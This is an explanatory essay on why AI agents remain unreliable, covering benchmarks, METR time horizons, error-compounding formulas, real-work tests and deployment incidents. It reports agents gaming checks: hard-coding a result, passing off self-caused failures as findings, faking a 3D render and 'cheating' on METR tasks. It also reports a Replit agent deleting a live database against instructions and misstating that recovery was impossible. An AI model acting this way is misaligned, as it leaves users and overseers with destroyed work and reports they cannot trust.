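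Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

The overall reliability score is of limited use for this comparison, because accuracy and reliability have different scales and even a poor agent can get a robustness score near 1, which leaves little room for improvement. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, but some of that correlation is built in, since an agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. The separate measures are more informative, and discrimination is the best evidence that accuracy can rise a long way without the rest of reliability improving with it.

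The final version of the study also corrected two problems. An earlier formula gave a consistency of zero to every task with mixed results, which made agents look worse than they were. Some agents could also find the GAIA answers online or in a file in their working folder. The conclusion about slow progress held after both corrections, though it depends on two benchmarks and one set of agent software for each.

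By late November 2026, Princeton University had published no scores for the newest models. Other tests suggest these models follow the same pattern. On OpenAI's internal safety benchmark for computer use, where lower is better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% and GPT-6 Astra 2.4%. But on Kelly and colleagues' exam of very easy questions, even the best models scored lower when they had to succeed consistently.

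### How errors add up

As with the Tower of Hanoi, small differences in reliability matter most on long tasks. If every step must be right and errors are independent, the chance of finishing a task of n steps is

success = (1 − e)ⁿ

where e is the error rate per step. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. To reach 99% over the whole task, it needs 99.99% per step.

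The formula assumes that every error is fatal. People make mistakes all the time and still finish long projects, because they notice most of their mistakes and put them right. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, the formula becomes

success = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

The next table shows what this does for an agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong.

| Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
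|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine out of ten of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. But repair works only if the agent notices an error while it can still be undone, and permanently deleting a document can't be undone. An agent also adds new errors when it "repairs" steps that were right.

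In a talk on the analysis of 2,184 agent runs, Kirgis (2025) reported that agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could verify a possible solution. That fits the formula, but tasks with a built-in check may also be easier. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the weaknesses of leading systems.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

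METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents can do. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so it can be written as

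odds of success = (T₅₀ ÷ t)ᵇ

where t is the length of the task, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is where the same curve gives odds of 4 to 1. None of this measures how long an agent can keep working, and agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

The estimates in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the last, which comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

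| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Since 2023, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this estimate was much too low.

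The test has too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Agents also cheat, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

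In November, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress was still exponential on tasks with checkable results. Models did worse where success required judgment, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

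The trend in time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

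Horizons at 80% are much shorter. METR's original estimates for GPT-5, in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Bengio and colleagues gave matching figures for the most capable systems in February 2026. The two horizons have been growing at about the same pace. If the 80% horizon is still about 5.5 times shorter, Opus 4.6's would be a little over two hours. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

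### What if agents fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to fill that gap in 2025. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time a task contains. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance with a half-life:

success = 0.5^(t ÷ T₅₀)

If Ord is right, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, meaning it completes half of all two-hour tasks, would complete 80% of tasks that take about 39 minutes. It could be trusted to succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 1 minute 45 seconds or less. In general, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would be 1.4% of it.

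Ord's rule predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR estimated 25 minutes. So GPT-5 failed on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict. One explanation is that a model cannot do some tasks, however short they are. If that were true of 11% of tasks at every length, and the rest followed Ord's rule, the 80% horizon would be 25 minutes.

Repeated runs support this explanation. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every attempt at every task near its horizon, six runs would give mixed results on 97% of those tasks. METR found mixed results on only about a third. GPT-5 always succeeded on another third and always failed on the rest. It therefore seems to have both fixed failures like Model A's and random ones like Model B's.

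Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. This conflicts with Ord's model, in which a 30-minute task contains 15 times as many chances to fail as a 2-minute one. It also makes the 25-minute figure fragile, because when difficulty barely changes with time, a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot.

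The table shows what three curves with the same 50% horizon imply for GPT-5.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Constant rate, with 11% of tasks impossible | METR's curve, extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | never | 30 seconds |

The last two curves match both of METR's estimates but give completely different 99% horizons. A 99% horizon calculated from those estimates is therefore unreliable, even though that level of reliability matters for an agent working without supervision.

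### Does reliability follow if you wait?

The time horizons also support the opposite view, that reliability comes with greater ability. When the whole curve shifts to longer tasks, the success rate at any fixed task length rises. If the horizon doubles every 131 days and the 80% horizon is 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon, agents reach 80% success at a given task length about 11 months after they reach 50%. They reach 99% a little over two years after 50% if the failure rate is constant, or almost three years after under METR's curve.

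Rabanser and colleagues respond to this objection by pointing out that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. They compare the objection to a similar one about fairness, that a perfect classifier treats every group equally well. This is true, but it doesn't help in judging the classifiers that exist.

Who is right depends on what people use the agents for. Harder benchmarks don't matter to an airline that wants its refunds handled correctly. Waiting is a reasonable strategy for a fixed job like this, as long as none of its tasks stay impossible. The reply is much stronger for a software company that gives each new model longer and harder work, because it will always be near the limit of what agents can do, where failures are common.

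The wait may also be longer than METR's figures suggest. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Agents also don't seem to be getting better at recognizing when they might be wrong as their ability grows, since their discrimination has hardly improved.

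### Trying again, voting and checking

Users can run the same model several times instead of waiting for a better one. This helps less if the model keeps making the same mistakes. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The table compares OpenAI's results with what four independent attempts would achieve if every task were equally hard.

| Model | One attempt | Within four attempts | Expected if independent |
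|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 99.98% |

With three more attempts, Astra solved 93% of the tasks it would fail on a single attempt, while Sol solved only 29% of its own. Sol failed most often on a single attempt, but retrying helped it least because most of its failures recurred every time.

Astra's 99.2% is also useful only if someone can pick out the successful attempt.

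Voting needs no checker, but it works only when the right answer is the most common one. Model B's rise from 80% to 94% with five votes depended on it having the same chance of being right on every question. If a model instead has a 90% chance on four-fifths of the questions and a 40% chance on the rest, again with two possible answers, its average is still 80%, but five votes raise it only to 86%. On the hard questions, accuracy falls from 40% to 32% because the majority is usually wrong.

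Using several agents instead of one doesn't solve the reliability problem if they all run on the same model. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which such agents tended to fail together, so engineers can't multiply their error rates to estimate how often they all fail. If an agent is wrong 10% of the time and an independent reviewer misses one error in ten, 1% of the work contains an undetected error. If the reviewer shares enough of the agent's blind spots to miss half of its errors, the figure is 5%.

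A good checker is the most powerful remedy. Suppose that an agent keeps trying until a checker accepts its answer, and that the checker accepts every right answer and a share m of the wrong ones. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × m)

A perfect checker (m = 0) accepts only correct answers, even if the agent needs a thousand attempts to produce one. This is how a proof checker such as Lean makes an unreliable model's mathematics dependable.

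With m = 0.1, if an agent is right 80% of the time, 98% of the answers that pass the checker are right. If the agent is right only 5% of the time, that share falls to 34%, and further attempts will not raise it. An imperfect checker is therefore least useful on the hardest tasks, where users would most like to rely on it.

Automatic tests can be imperfect in this way. Kirgis describes an agent running on DeepSeek V3 that had to reproduce a paper's results. It couldn't process one of the files, so it hard-coded a number and gave that as its answer. A test that checks only whether the number is plausible would accept this answer, and so would a second copy of the model that sees only the result. Catching it requires checking how the agent got the number.

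## How do partly reliable systems perform in real work?

The DeepSeek agent's hard-coded number would have looked fine to anyone who read only the result. Somebody has to find such mistakes at work, and the time this takes largely determines whether an unreliable system is worth using. Ordinary benchmarks don't measure that time, so some researchers give models real jobs and grade the results as an employer or client would.

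### Staff work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, began testing models on its own employees' work in February 2026. One researcher, Anson Ho, gave the best agents of the time three tasks, mostly from his own job, and they failed all three.

A larger test followed in October, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of experiments. Each of six models got about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt per task and no human help. Graders used a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

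*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean the models could take over 65% of the work. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments somebody could run.

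In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with too low a token budget, which limits how much text a model may produce. This caused 22% of the runs to end without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own setting had caused them. Someone who read only the summary would have been misled about the models, and would have had to open the individual runs to discover the error.

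Other tests have found agents similarly uncritical of their own results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's performance gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

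In Epoch's test, the models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. But Fable 5.1 usually makes acceptable basic charts on the first try, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it. The 65% average slightly understates how much of Epoch's work the models can do because it excludes this task, which they had more or less mastered.

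In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two newest leading models and four others. None met the standard for employees, although the two leading models have the highest scores on Epoch's own index of general capability.

Eleven tasks at one organisation are a small sample, and a single attempt at each can't show whether a model would fail the same task again. But the graders knew exactly what the work was for, which is rare in a benchmark.

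### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. The researchers bought past projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork and added some from elsewhere. The final 240 projects include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each consists of the client's brief, the necessary files and the work a professional delivered. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200.

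In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an agent succeeds on a project only if human evaluators decide that its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators judge each project and the majority decides. The paper reports that they agree 94.4% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

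At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of the failures and incomplete work, such as videos that stopped early, in 35.7%. Some agents drew a house that changed its design from one view to the next. Newer results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also tried out an AI judge:

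| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | not reported |

Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 of 240 projects. With a sample that size, its success rate on similar work could plausibly be between 12% and 21%. The rise from 2.5% is far too large to be chance, but not all of it comes from better models. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project. Fable 5 could spend $150, had up to 24 hours, and worked with a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety added this critic because agents tended to overrate their own work. Fable 5 has since had two successors, which may score higher.

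The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but accepted far too much work. Even if it recognised every good project, at most 35% of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted would have satisfied the human evaluators (6.25 ÷ 17.9). One project required GPT-5.5 to build a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and produce realistic pictures from it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, and agents are still weak at that kind of computer work.

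The time a project took the professional made little difference to whether the models succeeded, so METR's time horizons don't work for this mixture of jobs. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding projects that would take a person hours, but they still fail at transcribing music or playtesting a video game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

Results also depend heavily on the kind of work tested. OpenAI's GDPval is another test from autumn 2025 that compared models' work with that of professionals. Experts judged the best model's work to be at least as good as the professionals' in nearly half of the cases, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index at the time managed 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval concentrates on tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, whereas the projects in their index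 require a complete product.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 tasks from 55 branches of industry, all with results graders can verify. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4%. If a pass means full marks, it averaged 58% on the tasks it failed. As in Epoch's results, much of the failed work was more than half right, but someone would have to find which parts were wrong.

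The fields that are hardest for AI differ from test to test. An MIT study found lower success rates in skilled legal and IT work than in text-based tasks from construction and maintenance, according to Fortune (2026), while Epoch's models did relatively well at coding. A model that leads a test overall can still be weak in one field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields, but did badly at software engineering.

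### People working with AI

Most people use AI for part of a task, not all of it. In a survey by Epoch AI, 57% of workers who design computer systems or software used AI for that work, but only 10% had it do all or nearly all of it. For each of the other nine kinds of task in the survey, the share who had AI do all or nearly all of the work was below 7%. When AI helped with part of the work, workers said that 37% of tasks took less time. Time savings were most common when AI did the whole task.

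Whether AI helps depends on the task. In the 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, GPT-4 made consultants faster and better at 18 tasks but less accurate on one problem chosen because the model would get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved that problem, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. Graders still rated the GPT-4 users' recommendations as better written and argued, even when they were wrong, so a manager who judged the work by its polish would have put more trust in the less accurate group.

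In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. Those tasks took 19% longer, yet the developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent much of the time they might have saved reading, correcting and discarding code.

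METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original group now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. The experiment had become harder to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they might have had to do without it. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the true time saving is likely to be larger. The earlier 19% slowdown should therefore not be used to describe current tools.

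Passing automated tests doesn't make code ready to use either. In another METR study from 2026, maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests of a popular benchmark. They would have accepted only about half of the changes.

Studies of whole companies and markets have found large increases in the amount of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code wasn't obviously worse, but the same share of twice as many changes is still twice as many reversals. Developers under orders to produce more changes may also split their work into smaller ones, and a firm reverses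 a change only after someone notices a problem.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. The time spent on work other than coding could explain the gap between coding and releases. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and that reviewing, testing and deciding what to build take the other 64%. If only the coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or 77% of what it was, so the team can produce 30% more releases in the same time. Other explanations are possible, for example that some of the extra code was of little use.

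### When does an unreliable system save time?

Suppose that a task takes H minutes by hand, and a model gets it right with probability p. Instructing the model and checking its output takes c minutes. If the check finds a mistake, the person does the task again by hand. If nothing can slip through the check, the expected time is c + (1 − p)H, which is less than H when

c < p × H

If a task takes a person an hour and a model gets it right 80% of the time, using the model saves time on average as long as checking its work takes less than 48 minutes. If the model is right only 15% of the time, writing the instructions and checking the work must together take less than nine minutes to save time.

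The same rule applies to money. A client who gives a freelance project to an agent first, and hires a person if that fails, saves money only if the agent costs less than p times the freelancer's price. If Fable 5 used its full $150 on every project, the freelancer's price would have to be above about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158). The average project on the Remote Labor Index cost $633. Opus 4.8 succeeds less often but has a limit of $50, so it would break even at $600. These break-even prices would be lower if the agents spent less than their limits, and higher if the client's time for checking were included.

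Checks miss things, however. If a share m of the model's mistakes gets past the check, and each of these later costs L minutes, the expected cost becomes

c + (1 − p) × [(1 − m) × H + m × L]

In this example, a model does a one-hour task correctly 80% of the time, and there are three ways of checking its work. A quick look takes 3 minutes and misses half of the mistakes. A careful check takes 15 minutes and misses a tenth of them. For simplicity, the example leaves out the time needed to instruct the model.

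| Cost of a missed mistake | No check | Quick look | Careful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 5 hours | 60 minutes | 39 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 20 hours | 240 minutes | 129 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 40 hours | 480 minutes | 249 minutes | 74 minutes |

Checking is a waste of time when mistakes have minor consequences. If a missed mistake wastes 40 hours, the person should do the task by hand, because the expected loss is more than an hour even with the careful check.

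As a model improves, the way of working that takes the least time changes. If a missed mistake loses 20 hours, using the model starts to save time at a success rate of about 74%, but only with a careful 15-minute check. Above 97%, a quick 3-minute check is enough. Skipping the check saves time only above 99.5%. Between these thresholds, greater reliability brings modest savings because the checking time stays the same. This fits the view of Hong and colleagues that the economic effect of AI will grow as models meet the standard for complete tasks and people hand those tasks over.

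The formula assumes that people's own work is free of mistakes, which makes AI look worse than it is. It also assumes that a faulty result is worthless. If the person can repair it in 20 minutes, the model is worth using at a lower success rate. But the formula can also make AI look better than it is, because people tend to check less carefully when mistakes become rare, which can raise m as the model improves.

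### Failures in use

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him the data could not be restored, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating development databases from live ones. This is a much stronger safeguard than an instruction, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it even if it ignores what it was told.

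The same month, a user named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini command-line tool to move some files into a new folder. By his account, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Windows can treat the name of a nonexistent folder as a new name for the file being moved, so each file got the same name and overwrote the one before. The agent's first error was harmless and easy to repair, but it became serious because the agent did not check that the folder existed before taking steps it could not undo.

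A person's signature doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the work. In 2025, Deloitte produced reports for governments in Australia and Canada that contained fabrications, according to Fortune. The Australian report, which cost about A$440,000, included nonexistent references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded part of the fee. Looking up each reference would have taken a few hours at most, which would have been worthwhile by any reasonable estimate of L.

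Such cases show what can go wrong, but not how often, because nobody counts the tasks that agents complete without trouble. Surveys give some idea of how widespread the concern is. In December 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude interview more than 80,000 users about their hopes and worries. Unreliability was the most common worry, raised by just over a quarter of them, ahead of job losses. They used Claude and had agreed to be interviewed, so they were probably more favourable to AI than the public, and their answers concern the models of a year ago.

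### Are the remaining gaps still simple errors?

Ethan Mollick thinks the kinds of failures have changed. After testing Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, he called it "Jagged AGI", meaning that it is nearly as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer but still falls well behind in places. He wrote that the jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and is therefore harder to describe. He found that the model lacked taste and judgment.

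Mollick's examples support this for the kind of work he gave Fable. He asked it to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. Fable learned how the lights and the knob worked by studying the code of two control apps, then wrote six playable games on the first try. He also had it rebuild Auden's literature course, checked the result with the help of other AI systems, and found no major factual errors. Fable was weaker at interpretation. When asked why the rhythm or word choice of a poem mattered, it wrote confident readings without considering what Auden himself had said about it.

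However, Fable had set up other agents to compare the claims on the course website with their sources, which may be why Mollick found so few errors. When the same model has to answer from memory, as on AA-Omniscience, it still gives some false answers. Astra's token budget was also a simple but serious error, though it came from a slightly older model. Simple errors still occur, but a system with time and tools can catch many of them before a person sees the result.

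A gap in judgment can take the user more effort to deal with than a false reference. Anyone can look up whether a book exists, and one AI agent can check another's references. But seeing that a course is joyless or that an experiment would teach nobody anything requires knowing the subject and the purpose of the work. Fable corrected the course quickly, so nearly all the remaining effort was Mollick's and required his expertise.

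## Why are the failures so hard to foresee?

A user who knew in advance which tasks a model would get wrong could do those by hand and leave the rest unchecked. People can predict fairly well which tasks their colleagues will get wrong. Someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add two numbers, so nobody checks their addition. The same inference often fails with a model because its strengths depend on how developers trained it. Users also see too little of its work to find the weak spots.

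### Why ability is uneven

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that models improve fastest where training data and tests are plentiful. The internet is full of people's finished writing, but it rarely records how they noticed a mistake or decided to try another approach, so models have few examples of that checking to learn from.

The researchers asked GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro to build a web app with three chess puzzles, each solvable by checkmate in one move. Each model tried ten times, and none could do it reliably. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, then often put impossible positions on it. In one, it was White's turn although Black was in check. A beginner might have struggled with the code but would have tried out the puzzles. When the researchers pointed out the failures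 to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it kept composing positions the same way, although the chess software it had already imported could have caught the illegal ones.

Reinforcement learning adds to the unevenness because it works best where a program can score the result. Developers can easily create huge numbers of such tasks in mathematics and code, but no program can determine whether a literature course is joyless. METR's finding that models did worse on tasks that require judgment fits this explanation.

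Developers also tend to improve what they measure. Mineault and colleagues surveyed the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Nearly all tested abilities such as planning and logical reasoning. Only two clearly went beyond these to test adapting to unknown rules and working out what another person thinks. A language model classified the benchmarks, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

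One of these neglected abilities, adapting to unknown rules, has since improved a great deal. The researchers described it as a weakness of AI in August 2026, and a month later GPT-6 Astra all but mastered the games of ARC-AGI-3, which test it. This supports the idea that abilities improve once developers can measure them. Assuming that Astra wasn't trained on records of human thinking, such as eye movements and brain activity, its success also weakens the case for the researchers' proposal to train models on them.

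Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, describe training as a limited budget of adjustments that skills compete for. They predict that skills which get most of the early adjustments will stay ahead. More training towards the same narrow goal may not close the gap, but rewarding a neglected skill separately can revive it.

### An experiment with two known layers

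In a large model, nobody knows exactly which intermediate results a task requires, so it is hard to tell why the model failed. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, avoided this problem by training very small networks on an invented task with two known layers.

In each round, the network receives a board with four weights spread over five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weight in each slot. The upper layer uses only the total in the first slot. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a medium total leaves it unchanged. If the switch is on, the next board has a 50% chance of a high total and a 25% chance of a low one. If it is off, these chances are reversed. Tsiokos trained the networks only to predict the chances for the next board, not to add up the weights.

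He then used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's internal state. A probe could read the first slot's total on 26–37% of boards before training and 97–98% afterwards. For the other four slots, which don't affect the prediction, the figure fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. Training had made the lower layer readable only where the upper layer depended on it. The other totals may still have been present in a form that this kind of probe couldn't read.

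The networks' predictions were almost perfect on average, but on specially constructed sequences of boards, the worst were off by about 25 percentage points, as much as if the network had the switch in the wrong position. In a later set of runs, Tsiokos checked all 24,435 possible boards and found that three networks misread 473 between them. In 433 of these cases, the first slot's total was at or right next to one of the two cutoffs between low, medium and high. Fewer than 4% of all boards are that close to a cutoff, so testing a network on a random selection would probably have missed the problem.

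Tsiokos examined 162 longer sequences, and 42 produced errors above his limit. The imperfect lower layer explained 20 of these failures, in which the network had misread the current board. Three more came from the way the network carried information from one board to the next, and 19 remained unexplained.

Further experiments showed that networks can still fail when they have the right information. When Tsiokos gave networks the exact totals, with a separate input for every possible value, they misread at most two boards. When he gave them the same totals as ordinary numbers, they misread between 10 and 317. He also further trained networks that could add perfectly, this time on prediction alone. After a single training step, three that had got all 1,555 test sums right got only 393, 5 and 518 right.

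These comparisons used identical training data, so gaps in the data can't explain the differences. But the networks had only about 40,000 parameters, and Tsiokos trained three for each condition. Whether the same thing happens in large language models is still unknown.

### Do models fail where people expect?

Uneven ability would cause less trouble if models failed on the tasks that people find hard. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do, using 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families. The tasks were additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical chores such as rearranging a schedule. The researchers worded each task in 15 ways and used people's estimates to rate how likely an average person was to fail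 it.

On average, models did worse on tasks that people rated as harder, so people's sense of difficulty was a fairly good guide. But models also failed at easy tasks. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed with "3913 + 92 =". GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard tasks. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

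The older models often gave no usable answer, which a user could see at once. Newer models replaced many of these non-answers with plausible wrong answers, and GPT-4 almost never declined to answer. In most cases, models did not decline more often as tasks got harder. Kalai and colleagues attribute invented facts to grading that rewards guessing, and such grading would produce the same pattern.

In a second study, participants judged whether a model's answers were right. They accepted few enough wrong answers to be safe only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are easy to check. Futurism reports that participants misjudged answers between 10% and 40% of the time. Most were not experts, so a geographer would probably have done better on questions about cities.

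These results come from older models, and only some of them have a counterpart in tests of newer ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures in models from late 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they picked the examples by hand, so the collection doesn't show how common the failures were. Kelly and colleagues' exam suggests that models are now much more reliable on easy tasks, though less so when a model has to succeed every time. Whether a model declines to answer now depends largely on its developer, as the gap between Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience shows. Neither the exam nor AA-Omniscience asked people to predict or spot the failures.

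Trying a model out doesn't necessarily reveal its failures either. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) ran twelve models three times each on an assessment task in medical education. Several were flawless on one run and failed outright on another, so someone who tried one of these models only once could easily have ranked it among the best.

### What people conclude from one answer

Nobody can test a model on everything, so users generalise from the few answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how they do this. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task.

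For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimates of whether the other would be answered correctly. A right answer about a television sitcom, for instance, is no reason to expect correct arithmetic. When people did revise their estimates, they did so in predictable ways, and wrong answers affected them more than right ones. Inferences that would often be sensible about a person could be wrong about a model. For example, Llama 2 70B correctly tracked the positions of three football players through a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical problem.

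Vafa and colleagues also calculated how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. GPT-4 came first when wrongly expecting a success counted as much as wrongly expecting a failure. It came last when wrongly expecting a success counted 99 times as much, because its good answers led people to trust it on questions it got wrong. However, the eight scores in the second comparison all lay between 0.379 and 0.392, and the researchers used a small language model, trained on the survey, to estimate what people would expect. The results are good evidence that GPT-4 lost its advantage under the second weighting, but weak evidence that it was worse than the other models.

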